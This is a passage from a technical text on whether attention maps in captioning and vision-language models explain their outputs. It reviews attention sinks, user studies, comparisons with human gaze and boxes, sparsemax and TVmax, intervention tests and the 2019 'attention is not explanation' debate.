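In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) made that comparison for a system that answers questions about pictures. They measured how well its attention maps matched records of where people had looked. The average rank correlation was 0.32 when the system answered correctly and 0.31 when it didn't. Lu and colleagues had noticed something similar in their captioner, whose maps fell on reasonable regions even when the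 caption was wrong. They attributed the errors to poor counting and poor recognition of texture and fine categories, but this too is based on examples.

Counts over many answers can be somewhat informative. *Exploring Implicit Visual Misunderstandings in Multimodal Large Language Models through Attention Analysis* (2025) sorts a model's answers by whether the answer was right and whether the attention was right. It reports that attention accuracy on the wrong answers agreed with two established tests for hallucination, the description of things that aren't in the image. This measure helps to compare models, but it doesn't explain any single error.

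The errors have become rarer since 2015. In Murlidaran and Eckstein's comparison, the older captioners hallucinated significantly more often on film scenes than on COCO photographs, while the multimodal language models made very few such errors.

### Many layers and heads

A Transformer has several layers, each with several attention heads, and every head computes its own set of weights. Even the small question-answering system of Ray and colleagues, with 4 layers of 12 heads, produces 48 maps, so someone has to choose among them or combine them.

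Ray and colleagues tried several ways of doing this. They used separate images to pick the "best" head or layer, the one whose maps differed most clearly between right and wrong answers. The table shows the maps' average agreement with where people looked.

| Source of the map | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all heads in the last layer | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Best head, averaged over layers | 0.33 | 0.32 |
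| Best layer, averaged over heads | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best single head in a single layer | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Separate module trained to imitate people | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The last row shows the risk of choosing a map because it looks right. Its maps agree best with people, but they come from an added module that learned to predict where people look, not from the system's attention weights. Picking the most sensible-looking of 48 heads for each image is a milder form of the same mistake, because with so many heads, one will often fall on the object by chance.

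Averaging the heads is safer but hides a lot. In an invented example with 32 heads on a 14 by 14 grid, one head puts 0.9 of its weight on the frisbee and the rest spread theirs evenly. The average at the frisbee is only 0.033, so the sharp head is barely recognisable. That head might also have little effect on the output. Each head multiplies the vectors it attends to by a learned matrix before adding them to the result, and if that matrix shrinks them, even a weight of 0.9 contributes little. A reasonable compromise is to show the average together with one or two heads chosen in advance using other images, and to say which heads they are.

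What a map shows also depends on which computation its weights come from. *Visual Analytics for Efficient Image Exploration and User-Guided Image Captioning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) linked caption words to image regions with BLIP, a Transformer model that can write captions and can also check whether a finished caption fits an image. The weights came from the checking function, which processes the caption in both directions, so a map for "frisbee" can depend on the words after it. The map may be a good guide to where the frisbee is, but it doesn't record the weights that BLIP used while writing.

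Recent vision-language models feed the image into a language model as a series of tokens, one per patch, ahead of the text. Each text token then attends to the image tokens and to all the text before it. The row of weights labelled "bird" usually belongs to the step at which the model takes "bird" as input and predicts the next word, so the weights from the step that predicted "bird" are in the previous row. If the model splits a word into several tokens, their maps also need to be combined. *H-POPE* (2024) similarly averaged relevance maps, which estimate each patch's effect on a token, across the tokens that named the object in question or gave the answer. It then enlarged the result and laid it over the image.

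Maps can also mislead when the image weights are rescaled to sum to one, as in *ClueTracer* (2026), because this hides how much of the total attention went to the image. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024) found that models gave very little attention to the image tokens when they answered questions designed to make them hallucinate. The image's total share of attention should therefore be reported with the map, as should the sentinel's weight in an LSTM captioner. *ClueTracer* also found that in models that reason at length before answering, the attention from the output to the image spreads to many irrelevant regions as the reasoning drifts. The attention from the question to the image was weak because the models are not trained to align the two.

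### Bright spots that mean nothing

In many vision-language models, a few image tokens get a high weight whatever the word is. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) show this for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, in *See What You Are Told*. The same irrelevant patches got high weights for both "knife" and "cup". They call these patches visual attention sinks, after a similar effect in language models, where the start-of-text marker or a full stop can get a large share of the attention.

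A sink can be recognised from its vector, without looking at the picture. In this model, two particular positions of a sink token's hidden vector, numbers 1415 and 2533, hold extremely large values. Kang and colleagues divide the larger of the two by the typical size of the vector's entries:

$$\phi(\mathbf{x}) = \max_{d \,\in\, \{1415,\,2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} x_j^2}}$$

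They count a token as a sink if $\phi$ is at least 20. With $D = 4096$ entries, as in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a single entry then accounts for at least about a tenth of the vector's squared length. The two positions depend on the underlying language model, so they have to be identified again for each one.

When Kang and colleagues removed the sink tokens, performance hardly changed. When they instead moved weight from the sinks to other image tokens, in heads they had identified as focusing on the image, performance improved on a range of tasks. The weight on a sink seems to be mostly attention that had no more useful target. The sentinel of Lu and colleagues let the model put such weight outside the image, so that readers of the map would not mistake it for the model looking at part of the image.

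On a stretched map, sinks also dim everything else. If a sink has a weight of 0.30 and the patch on the bird 0.05, the bird appears at about a sixth of full brightness. Removing the tokens that pass the test and rescaling the rest corrects this, but the removed weight should be stated. Subtracting the average map over all words is simpler and needs no access to the hidden vectors, but it also removes an object that mattered for every word, such as a single dog that fills the frame.

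The resulting map will look more plausible, but we still don't know whether the remaining spots affected the word, since the sinks show that a high weight can have almost no effect.

### Whether maps help people predict a model

If attention maps explain a model, people who see them should be better at predicting what it will do. Researchers have tested this mainly with question answering, where answers are clearly right or wrong.

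For *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues collected 28,000 responses from 280 online workers. Each worker saw one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 different images. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. In some conditions, they also saw the model's attention map, a Grad-CAM map (which uses gradients to estimate which parts of the image mattered) or the model's confidence in its top five answers.

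None of these made a statistically significant difference, but feedback helped. Workers who learned, during the first 50 images, what the model had actually done were 13.09 percentage points better at predicting failures in the other 50. They predicted the model's exact answers 51.11 percent of the time, compared with 21.27 percent without feedback. The researchers say that when they tried the task themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations.

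Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, got a more favourable result with 90 participants and 10,513 trials. One group saw no explanations, and the other five saw attention maps, other explanations or a mixture. All five predicted whether the system would answer correctly better than the first group did, but the gain was significant only on questions the system got wrong. The reported tests don't separate out the group that saw plain attention maps. They also treat each trial as independent, although each group had only 15 people, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 10,513 independent trials.

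A year later, Ray and colleagues found no benefit from ordinary attention maps. They then added error maps, which mark the regions that led a second network to predict that the first model's answer would be wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When the system was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 57.18 | 64.02 | 49.31 |
| Attention map, last-layer average | 56.87 | 63.16 | 49.56 |
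| Best single head and error map | 60.00 | 59.53 | 60.42 |
| Human-like map and error map | 60.13 | 65.21 | 55.06 |

The way people used attention maps may explain why the maps didn't help. People expected a right answer when the map highlighted the relevant region, but maps highlighted it almost as often when the answer was wrong. With the best single head and an error map, people caught 11 percentage points more of the failures but misjudged about 4 points more of the successes, so part of the change came from people expecting failure more often. The second network was right about 70 percent of the time, so people would have done better if they had been told its prediction.

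The wider literature is just as mixed. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for image classification and related tasks, most of them with Grad-CAM. Of the 47 that included a condition without maps, 55.3 percent found a benefit on at least one measure, 29.8 percent found a harm and 70.2 percent found no effect. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report several outcomes. When the task was to judge the AI, the maps helped mostly in cases where the AI was wrong, as in the study by Alipour and colleagues. Müller also points out that a heatmap shows where a model attends but not what it does with the information, a limit that no drawing method removes.

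None of these experiments used captions, which give a reader a separate map for every word and so more chances to find a pattern that isn't there. A team that needs to anticipate a captioning model's errors would probably learn more from fifty images with the model's captions than from fifty attention maps.

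## Comparing the map with what people mark or look at

Smoothing, the brightness scale and the choice of example may do much to make an attention map look convincing. Comparing the attention weights with a human record gives a numerical measure of how closely the two match. Some researchers have used boxes that people drew around the thing a phrase names, and others have recorded where people looked while describing a picture or answering a question about it.

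### The share of attention inside the marked region

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, a preprint published the following year by a different group from the one behind Prophet Attention, proposed the simplest such score. It adds up the attention weights that fall inside the region $R_t$ that people marked for word $y_t$:

$$\text{AC}(y_t) = \sum_{i \in R_t} \hat{\alpha}_{ti}$$

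Here $\hat{\alpha}_{ti}$ are the weights after enlarging the map to the size of the image and rescaling it to sum to one. In the paper's illustration, the marked box contains weights of 0.12, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.12, so the attention correctness is 0.54, meaning that a little more than half of the attention fell where people said the object was.

A phrase such as "a group of people" has one box for several words, and "of" has no region of its own. Liu and colleagues therefore gave each phrase the highest score among its words, which slightly favours the model. For example, suppose each of two words independently scored 0.2 or 0.4 with equal chance. The average word would score 0.30, but the higher of the two scores would average 0.35. Liu and colleagues report that using the average instead left their main conclusions unchanged.

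A score of 0.54 means little without the size of the box. Uniform attention gives every location the same weight, so its score is the box's share of the image. If the box covers 10 percent of the image, uniform attention scores 0.10 and 0.54 is a good result. If the box covers 60 percent, as it might in a portrait, uniform attention scores 0.60, so the model did worse than uniform attention.

### Soft attention on Flickr30k

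Liu and colleagues rebuilt the soft-attention captioner of Xu and colleagues and scored its attention maps against the Flickr30k Entities boxes on 1,000 Flickr30k test images. The boxes are tied to phrases in human captions, and the model usually writes a different caption, so they scored the maps in two ways.

| Caption | Noun phrases before exclusions | Uniform attention | Soft attention |
|---|---|---|---|
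| Reference caption, forced on the model | 14,566 | 0.321 | 0.384 |
| Model's own caption, matching phrases only | 909 | 0.400 | 0.520 |

In both cases they left out phrases with no box or with a box that covered the whole image.

In the first test, the model received each word of the human caption in place of its own choice. Soft attention beat the uniform baseline by about 6 points, but 62 percent of its weight still fell outside the box. Some of this may not be a mistake, because the model computes the weights for a word before it receives that word. If the human caption begins "A dog" and the model was about to write "A man", its weight may have fallen on the man, which the score counts as an error.

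The second test avoids the problem by keeping only phrases that the model wrote itself and that also appear, word for word, in a human caption of the same image. If the model writes "A dog jumping over a hurdle" and a person wrote "A cat jumping over a hurdle", only "a hurdle" counts. But this rule discards most of the model's mistakes, so the 0.520 describes maps for phrases the model got right. It leaves fewer than one phrase per image on average, and the boxes for those phrases are larger than usual.

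The size of the object makes a large difference. Liu and colleagues divided the matched phrases into three equal groups by box size:

| Box size | Uniform attention | Soft attention | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.120 | 0.248 | 0.129 |
| Medium | 0.373 | 0.537 | 0.164 |
| Large | 0.736 | 0.812 | 0.076 |

The highest score comes with the smallest gain over uniform attention, because uniform attention already puts most of its weight inside a large box. On small objects, soft attention put twice as much weight in the box as uniform attention would, but three quarters of its weight still fell outside. Some of that outside weight probably falls on annotation vectors that contain information about the object, since each vector depends on pixels well beyond its own grid square.

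### Better maps and better captions

The claim that better attention goes with better captions comes from the same experiment. Liu and colleagues sorted the test images into thirds by attention correctness. BLEU-4 was 28.1 in the highest third, 26.1 in the middle and 25.4 in the lowest. METEOR was 23.01, 21.94 and 21.14, in the same order.

This correlation does not show that attention caused the better captions. The most obvious alternative explanation is object size. A photograph filled by one dog gets a high score under almost any attention weights, and it is probably also easy to describe. The top third is likely to contain many such photographs because the images were sorted by raw score rather than by gain over uniform attention. Even the lowest third did much better than the model's BLEU-4 score of 20.1 on the full test set, presumably because the thirds exclude images where no phrase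 matched.

A fairer comparison would use images with boxes of similar size, or sort images by the gain over the baseline. Even then, an uncluttered image could help the attention and the decoder separately. Testing for a causal effect requires changing the attention while keeping the images the same.

### Where people look

Boxes record what a phrase refers to, which may differ from what a person needs to see. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) collected data closer to what a person needs to see. Online workers saw a blurred image with a question and its answer, and sharpened as little of the image as they could while leaving enough for someone else to answer. A second group then answered the questions from the partly sharpened images with 78.7 percent accuracy, compared with 80.0 percent for the original images, so the marked areas contained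 nearly everything needed to answer. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) notes that workers add noise to the maps when they sharpen irrelevant areas.

Das and colleagues reduced human and model attention maps to a 14 by 14 grid, ranked the locations in each by weight and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The maps from two soft-attention question-answering models had correlations between 0.25 and 0.26 with the human maps, while maps from two people had a correlation of 0.62. A saliency model, which predicts where people look in a picture when they have no question to answer, reached 0.50.

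The saliency model's lead came mostly from favouring the centre of the image. A central blob that was the same for every image had a correlation of 0.46 with the human maps. When Das and colleagues kept only the human maps that did not favour the centre, the saliency model's correlation fell to −0.06 and that of the best attention map fell to 0.11. The attention maps therefore reflected the question only slightly.

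The first large comparison for captioning came three years later, when He, Tavakoli and colleagues recorded the gaze of five people as they described 1,000 pictures aloud (*Human Attention in Image Captioning*, 2019). People looked at 96 percent of the objects they mentioned, but mentioned only 44 percent of those they looked at. Gaze during captioning therefore includes a lot of searching for something worth saying, so a map of what supported each word should differ from a map of gaze.

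They compared this gaze with soft attention of the kind Xu and colleagues introduced, averaged over all the words of the caption. Their measure rescales a map to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then averages its values at the points people looked at, so the chance score is zero. Soft attention scored 1.13. A saliency model trained on the gaze of people viewing images freely, without captioning them, scored 1.62. The order of looking also differed. After aligning the two sequences in time, He and colleagues found an average distance of 0.8 between them, on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

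Agreement with gaze also had almost no relation to caption quality. Across images, CIDEr scores had a correlation of 0.01 with agreement on where the model attended and −0.05 with the mismatch over time. This makes it harder to believe that human-like attention produces good captions, though it doesn't refute the pattern on Flickr30k, which was measured against boxes rather than gaze.

For 78 percent of the regions that people looked at while captioning, He and colleagues found a feature map in the VGG encoder that responded strongly there, although the encoder had not been trained for captioning. The annotation vectors may therefore already contain much of the selection that people make before attention assigns any weights, and a map of the weights would not show it.

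### A uniform map that agrees with people

By 2026, the results for soft attention looked better at first sight. Christian and colleagues recorded the gaze of 22 people describing 200 COCO photographs and correlated it with attention maps from captioners the researchers had trained. The soft-attention LSTM with a convolutional encoder reached a rank correlation of 0.222, which is 89 percent of the correlation between two people, itself only 0.248. A Transformer decoder with the same encoder reached 61 percent, even though the researchers had chosen the attention head that matched people best.

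Yet the LSTM's maps were almost uniform. Their entropy was about 0.999 of the maximum, equivalent to attention spread evenly over 195 of the 196 locations. Human gaze was equivalent to an even spread over about 26 locations. A ranking depends only on the order of the weights, so a difference in the fourth decimal place counts as much as a sharp peak.

Each map also averaged the attention for all the words in a caption, which hides differences between words. If nine words each had their weight spread over a different set of about 22 locations, the average would look just as flat. The near-perfect entropy therefore doesn't prove that the map for each word was flat, and the 89 percent figure doesn't show whether the right word went with the right place.

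Much of the agreement again comes from the centre of the picture. Christian and colleagues predicted where people would look in each photograph by averaging their gaze over the other 199. This prediction used nothing from the photograph itself, yet it reached 94 percent of the human level and beat all four of their trained models. When they statistically removed the prediction's contribution, the soft-attention LSTM's score fell from 89 to 54 percent. One large open vision-language model, Molmo 7B-D, kept 89 percent, but that figure again comes from the one head out of 784 that best matched gaze.

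Two measures can disagree about how closely the same maps match human gaze. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared gaze with explanation maps for networks that classify birds, chest X-rays and facial expressions. For one type of network, one measure showed almost perfect overlap between the maps and gaze, while another showed almost no linear correlation. Anyone who reports agreement with people should therefore give at least two measures, one that depends on the sizes of the weights and one that doesn't, and compare the scores on both with those of a uniform map and a central blob.

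### What a test of hard attention would measure

Of these gaze and marking studies, only those by He and colleagues and by Christian and colleagues concern captioning, and none of the studies tested hard attention. Liu and colleagues, who worked with boxes, did not test it either. This evidence provides no support for claims that people attend to one thing at a time and that hard attention is therefore closer to human vision.

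Attention correctness would be easy to apply to hard attention. A sampled location scores 1 if it falls inside the box and 0 if it falls outside. Over many draws from the same state, the average score approaches the total weight inside the box, which is the probability of sampling a location there.

Scoring a hard-attention model by the posterior over locations would give a different result from scoring it by its attention weights. In the earlier "frisbee" example, the model would score 0.84 by the posterior and 0.3 by its attention weights. A study would have to state which it used, because comparing soft weights with hard posteriors would favour hard attention simply because the posterior is computed with the word known.

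### Training the weights on human boxes

If the maps agree poorly with people, one remedy is to make agreement part of the training. Liu and colleagues added a second loss to the usual one for predicting words:

$$L_{t,\text{attn}} = -\sum_{i} \beta_{ti} \log \alpha_{ti}$$

The target weights $\beta_{ti}$ are spread evenly over the marked region and are zero elsewhere. Words with no marked region, such as "is", add nothing to the loss. If the region covers $n$ locations and the model spreads a total weight of $m$ evenly over them, the loss is $\log n - \log m$, where $m$ is the attention correctness on the grid. The model therefore trains on nearly the same quantity that the test measures.

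COCO has no boxes for phrases, but it has outlines of objects from 80 classes. Liu and colleagues matched caption nouns to these classes by the similarity of their word vectors, so the target for "boy" was the outline of a person. The matches are rough. In a picture of a girl and a woman, each word was matched to both people. "Kitchen" was matched to spoons and ovens until Liu and colleagues gave scene words a target spread evenly over the image.

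| Measure | Ordinary soft attention | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k, correctness with forced captions | 0.384 | 0.433 |
| Flickr30k, correctness in own captions | 0.520 | 0.579 |
| Flickr30k, small boxes in own captions | 0.248 | 0.368 |
| Flickr30k, BLEU-4 | 20.1 | 21.0 |
| Flickr30k, METEOR | 19.10 | 19.21 |
| COCO, BLEU-4 | 26.9 | 27.6 |
| COCO, METEOR | 24.46 | 24.78 |

The maps improved most on small objects, where a map is most useful. The captions improved a little, but differences in implementation can affect scores more than supervision does. The unsupervised model that Liu and colleagues rebuilt scored 1.0 BLEU-4 points higher on Flickr30k, and 2.6 points higher on COCO, than Xu and colleagues had reported for the same design.

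This is still better evidence than the comparison of thirds, because both models captioned the same test images and differed in how their attention was trained. But it doesn't show why the captions improved. The attention scores depend on the LSTM's hidden state, so the extra loss also trains the LSTM, which may learn to encode the next noun earlier. The gain could come from that change in the LSTM as well as from a better context vector.

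He et al. instead trained a network to predict where people look while captioning, and let soft attention choose only among regions around those places. On COCO, CIDEr rose from 81.0 to 90.7. CIDEr still rose to 88.9 when the gaze predictor was trained on people looking freely, so most of the gain did not depend on gaze recorded during captioning. Their captioner also processed each region with additional networks, which may account for some of the gain.

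### Weights that can reach zero

Another approach, which needs no human annotation, replaces the softmax with sparsemax. Sparsemax returns the non-negative weights that sum to one and lie closest to the scores. It subtracts the same threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the remaining values sum to one.

With invented scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, subtracting a threshold of 0.3 from each would make the results sum to one, but the third would be −0.2, so that location gets zero weight. For the remaining two, the threshold is (1.0 + 0.8 − 1)/2 = 0.4, which gives the weights below.

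| Score | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0 |

If one location's score is at least 1 higher than every other score, sparsemax gives that location all the weight. The context vector is then that location's annotation vector, as in hard attention, but without sampling. Ordinary backpropagation still works, although a location with zero weight normally gets no gradient through its own score.

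Sparsemax improves agreement with what people mark only when the highest scores are already in the right place. Attention correctness would rise from 0.45 to 0.6 if a person had marked the first location in the table, but it would fall from 0.18 to 0 if they had marked the third. A rank correlation would hardly change, since the order of the locations stays the same apart from ties at zero.

Martins, Niculae and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention*, applied sparsemax to captioning and added a version for images that they call TVmax. An object usually covers several neighbouring locations, and sparsemax may select a scattered few of them. TVmax adds a penalty on differences between the weights of neighbouring locations:

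$$\text{TVmax}(\mathbf{z}) = \arg\min_{\mathbf{p}} \; \frac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf{p} - \mathbf{z} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i \sim j} |p_i - p_j|$$

The minimum is over non-negative weights $\mathbf{p}$ that sum to one, $\mathbf{z}$ contains the scores, and the last sum covers pairs of neighbours on the grid. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives sparsemax. As $\lambda$ increases, adjacent locations tend to get exactly equal weights, so the map divides into patches of uniform weight. *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention* (Niculae and Blondel, 2017) had earlier used the same idea to select runs of adjacent words.

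The captioner was an LSTM with attention over an 8 by 8 grid. For COCO images, people rated the captions and the relevance of the attended areas from 1 to 5.

| Weight function | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | Caption rating | Relevance of attention | Image area with zero weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 29.9 | 96.7 | 3.50 | 3.38 | none |
| Sparsemax | 31.5 | 99.0 | 3.71 | 3.89 | 34% |
| TVmax | 29.9 | 97.4 | 3.87 | 4.10 | 25% |

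Sparsemax scored better on automatic metrics, but people preferred TVmax's captions and attention maps. TVmax gives zero weight to less of the image than sparsemax does, so the raters apparently responded more to compact shapes than to the number of zeros. Even sparsemax is less sparse than its name suggests, leaving some weight on about 42 of the 64 locations on average.

Relevance ratings may have risen partly because people prefer how sparse maps look. Zhao and colleagues found that people favour maps with values close to all-or-nothing, and sparse maps fit that description better than softmax maps. The three models also wrote different captions, so the raters judged maps for different words. Scoring the three weight functions with attention correctness on the same forced captions would remove both problems.

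A location with zero weight in these sparse maps can still affect the predicted word through the LSTM's hidden state. The model of Martins and colleagues has two attention steps for each word. The first feeds the LSTM and always uses softmax. Only the second, which feeds the word prediction, uses sparsemax or TVmax. A zero would rule out direct visual input from a location only if every attention step used a sparse function.

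### When the map is right and the word comes from elsewhere

High agreement with people, measured against a proper baseline, is evidence of plausibility, meaning that the weights contain information about where the named thing is. That is enough for tasks such as cropping a photograph around a dog or linking a word to a clickable region. For these, the map only has to highlight the right place, and the user doesn't need to know how the model chose the word.

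Supervised attention shows how a map can agree with human annotations without being faithful to what the model used. The attention loss trains the weights directly, regardless of how the decoder uses the context vector. Suppose a captioner's gate multiplied every context vector by 0.01, so that it wrote almost entirely from the preceding words and the averaged image features. Training on human boxes could still raise its attention correctness to 0.95. Its maps would then agree with human annotations better than any in the studies above, but moving the weights to the opposite corner of the image would barely change its captions.

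The same gap can arise without supervision, as in the example of the frisbee painted over with grass. A faithful map can also score badly if the captioner infers "frisbee" from the woman's arm, because the map highlights the arm and the box is around the frisbee. Human markings record which regions were enough for a person, but Das and colleagues observed that being enough doesn't make a region necessary. If the area around a cat is enough to name the animal, so is any larger area that contains it, and perhaps a scattering of its pixels would be too. Human markings contain no information about the model, so an intervention test is needed to find out which of these regions it relied on.

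## Testing whether the map accounts for the word

An intervention test changes something the captioner uses and measures how far the probability of the word falls. It needs a control, because almost any damage to a picture makes almost any word less likely. In the earlier example, painting grass over the frisbee lowered the probability of "frisbee" from 0.60 to 0.57. If painting over an equal area elsewhere lowers it to 0.58, the frisbee itself accounts for only 0.01 of the fall. The number to report is the difference between the two altered versions:

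$$\Delta = p(y_t \mid \text{control change}) - p(y_t \mid \text{change to the attended part})$$

Both versions should keep the preceding words fixed. Otherwise the model may begin a different sentence and drop the word for reasons unrelated to the attention at that step. For unlikely words, the ratio of the two probabilities is more informative than the difference, since a fall from 0.02 to 0.002 is only 0.018 but makes the word ten times less likely.

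### Five tests and their controls

| Change | Control | What may be unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the attended pixels | Hide an equal area elsewhere | Flat patches with sharp edges |
| Remove the attended annotation vectors | Remove vectors elsewhere with the same total weight | A context vector of unusual length or mixture |
| Shuffle or replace the weights | Shuffle only the low weights and leave the peak in place | Several scattered peaks, or a peak that never goes with this hidden state |
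| Force hard attention to another location | Draw again from the model's own weights | A location the model rarely samples in this state |
| Keep the image and change the preceding words | Change as many other words | Broken grammar or an odd phrase |

Hiding pixels requires the least access to the model, so Murlidaran and Eckstein could use it even on models with largely unpublished designs. If hiding a region lowers the word's probability more than hiding a control patch does, the word depended on those pixels. The test doesn't show how the pixels reached the decoder, because they also affect the average of the whole image, the neighbouring annotation vectors, the earlier context vectors and the weights themselves. The result is also ambiguous if the probability doesn't fall, because a second frisbee in the picture could supply the same word. A patch of empty sky is too weak a control,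 so it is better to average over patches in several places, some of them on other objects. Repeating the test with a blurred patch instead of a grey one helps to rule out an effect of the patch itself.

Removing annotation vectors narrows the question to the attention step. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, did this with text classifiers by setting the weights of a set $R$ to zero and rescaling the others:

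$$\alpha'_{ti} = \frac{\alpha_{ti}}{1 - \sum_{k \in R} \alpha_{tk}} \qquad \text{for } i \notin R$$

Without the rescaling, the attention layer's output would shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training.

The control should remove as much attention weight as the test does. In the earlier map, with one weight of 0.43 and 195 weights of 0.003, removing the peak changes the context vector a great deal, while removing one random location barely changes it. To match the peak's weight, the control has to remove about 148 of the other locations. Neighbouring vectors also contain information about the frisbee, so removing only the brightest location may leave much of that information in the context vector. A small effect therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the frisbee.

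Shuffling the attention weights assigns the same values to different locations, which tests whether their positions mattered. The test is uninformative when the weights are nearly uniform, because shuffling them changes almost nothing. Moving the whole map sideways is a milder change, since the bright area stays compact. If the decoder still produces the same word after either change, it may have ignored the context vector, or the vectors at the new locations may have supported the same word.

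The last test keeps the photograph and replaces "riding" with "beside" in "a man riding a". If the probability of the original next word falls sharply, that word depended on "riding". The model may still have needed the image to choose "riding", so the fall doesn't show that the image was irrelevant. Replacing a word with another that fits the sentence is safer than deleting it, because deletion leaves a sentence unlike the training captions.

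### Why forcing a location suits hard attention

A decoder trained with hard attention receives one annotation vector at a time, so forcing it to another location still gives it the kind of input it learned from. A fall in the word's probability is therefore less likely to be an artefact of unfamiliar input. The combination of location and preceding words can still be unusual, since the decoder has hardly ever received the vector from a location that has a weight of 0.001 after those words. The advantage is also smaller for a model trained with the 2015 recipe, which used blends of vectors for about half the images.

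With soft attention, forcing the decoder to use one location replaces a weighted average of 196 vectors with a single vector. A weighted average of differing vectors is usually shorter than those vectors are on average, so the single vector may be longer than the inputs this decoder usually receives. The word could become less likely simply because the decoder handles such inputs badly.

The evidence from translation only partly answers this objection. When Deng and colleagues tested a soft-attention model using only its few highest-weighted source words, its performance fell little, so its decoder could work with single vectors. But these were the words the model already weighted most heavily, and its attention was sharp enough that many training blends were probably close to a single vector. A captioner that spreads its weight over 196 locations is much further from its training when it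 is forced to use a location it would have given almost no weight.

Before running the test on a soft captioner, it helps to force attention onto the highest-weighted location and check whether ordinary words keep a reasonable probability. If their probabilities collapse even there, forcing attention onto other locations will provide little evidence of where the model looked.

### Two words with the same probability

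In an invented example, a hard-attention captioner gives "surfboard" a probability of 0.62 after "a man riding a" and gives "frisbee" the same probability after "a woman holding a". In both maps, the sampled location is on the object the word names.

| Change | "surfboard" | "frisbee" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random location at this step | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Unrelated photograph throughout, same words | 0.45 | 0.02 |
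| "beside" in place of the verb | 0.09 | 0.40 |

Forcing the model to attend to random locations hardly changes the probability of "surfboard" but almost eliminates that of "frisbee". Only "frisbee" depended on where the model looked at that step, although the attention maps for the two words would look equally convincing.

The third row shows why this conclusion applies only to that step. Substituting an unrelated photograph lowers the probability of "surfboard" by 0.17, so the original picture did contribute, mostly through the starting average and the earlier samples, though less than the verb did. These drops needn't add up to 0.62, since the verb and the picture can supply the same information.

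Random locations can fall on the object itself. Suppose an elephant fills half the grid, and "elephant" has a probability of 0.62 from every location on the elephant and 0.07 from every other location. The average over random locations is about 0.35, which makes the word look less dependent on the elephant than it is. It is better to exclude the object and a margin of about four grid squares around the sampled location, where the vectors share much of their input with the sampled one. Computing the prediction from every remaining location also avoids relying on a few random draws.

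### The dispute over attention in language models

In 2019, three groups of researchers tested whether attention weights explain the output of text models. Their models classified film reviews, news articles and medical records, among other texts. An encoder turned each word into a vector, attention averaged these vectors, and an output layer made the prediction from the average.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, expected faithful attention weights to agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights to give different predictions. To test the first expectation, they compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving each word out. On film reviews, the rank correlation with gradients was about 0.37 when a recurrent encoder read the text in both directions, and about 0.65 when a simple encoder processed each word separately. For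 the recurrent model, the correlation with the effect of leaving words out was about 0.30. They acknowledged that neither measure is a ground truth and that many irrelevant words can add noise to a rank correlation.

To test the second property, that different weights should give different predictions, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 in classification tasks. In one negative review, the model put much of the weight on "waste". Other weights, which emphasised "was", gave the same prediction, and random shuffling changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace concluded that either map would give a reader a misleading account of the prediction. In diabetes records, however, changing the weights often changed a positive prediction,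 probably because a few words in the record revealed the diagnosis.

Serrano and Smith asked the narrower question of whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. Removing the highest-weighted vector usually changed the output more than removing a random one, which is evidence in favour of attention, but in the vast majority of cases it didn't change the model's decision. Serrano and Smith then removed vectors in order until the decision changed. In ten of their 16 models with encoders, ranking by gradient took fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half of the test texts.

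Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied mainly to Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights. That search had detached the weights from the network that computes them and chosen new ones for each text separately. It showed that the output layer could give nearly the same prediction with other weights, but not that any trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can offer one explanation without being the only one.

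They therefore trained a complete adversarial model to copy the original model's predictions while moving its weights away:

$$L = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' output probabilities. The subscripts $a$ and $b$ stand for the adversary and the original. On film reviews, the average TVD between their predictions was only 0.014, while the adversary's weights were 0.405 away from the originals, out of a maximum of about 0.69. Alternative weights therefore exist in trained models, though they were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found one text at a time.

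Wiegreffe and Pinter next tested whether the weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. The results are F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms.

| Dataset | Original model | Original design, uniform weights | Simple network, uniform weights | Simple network, original weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
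|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
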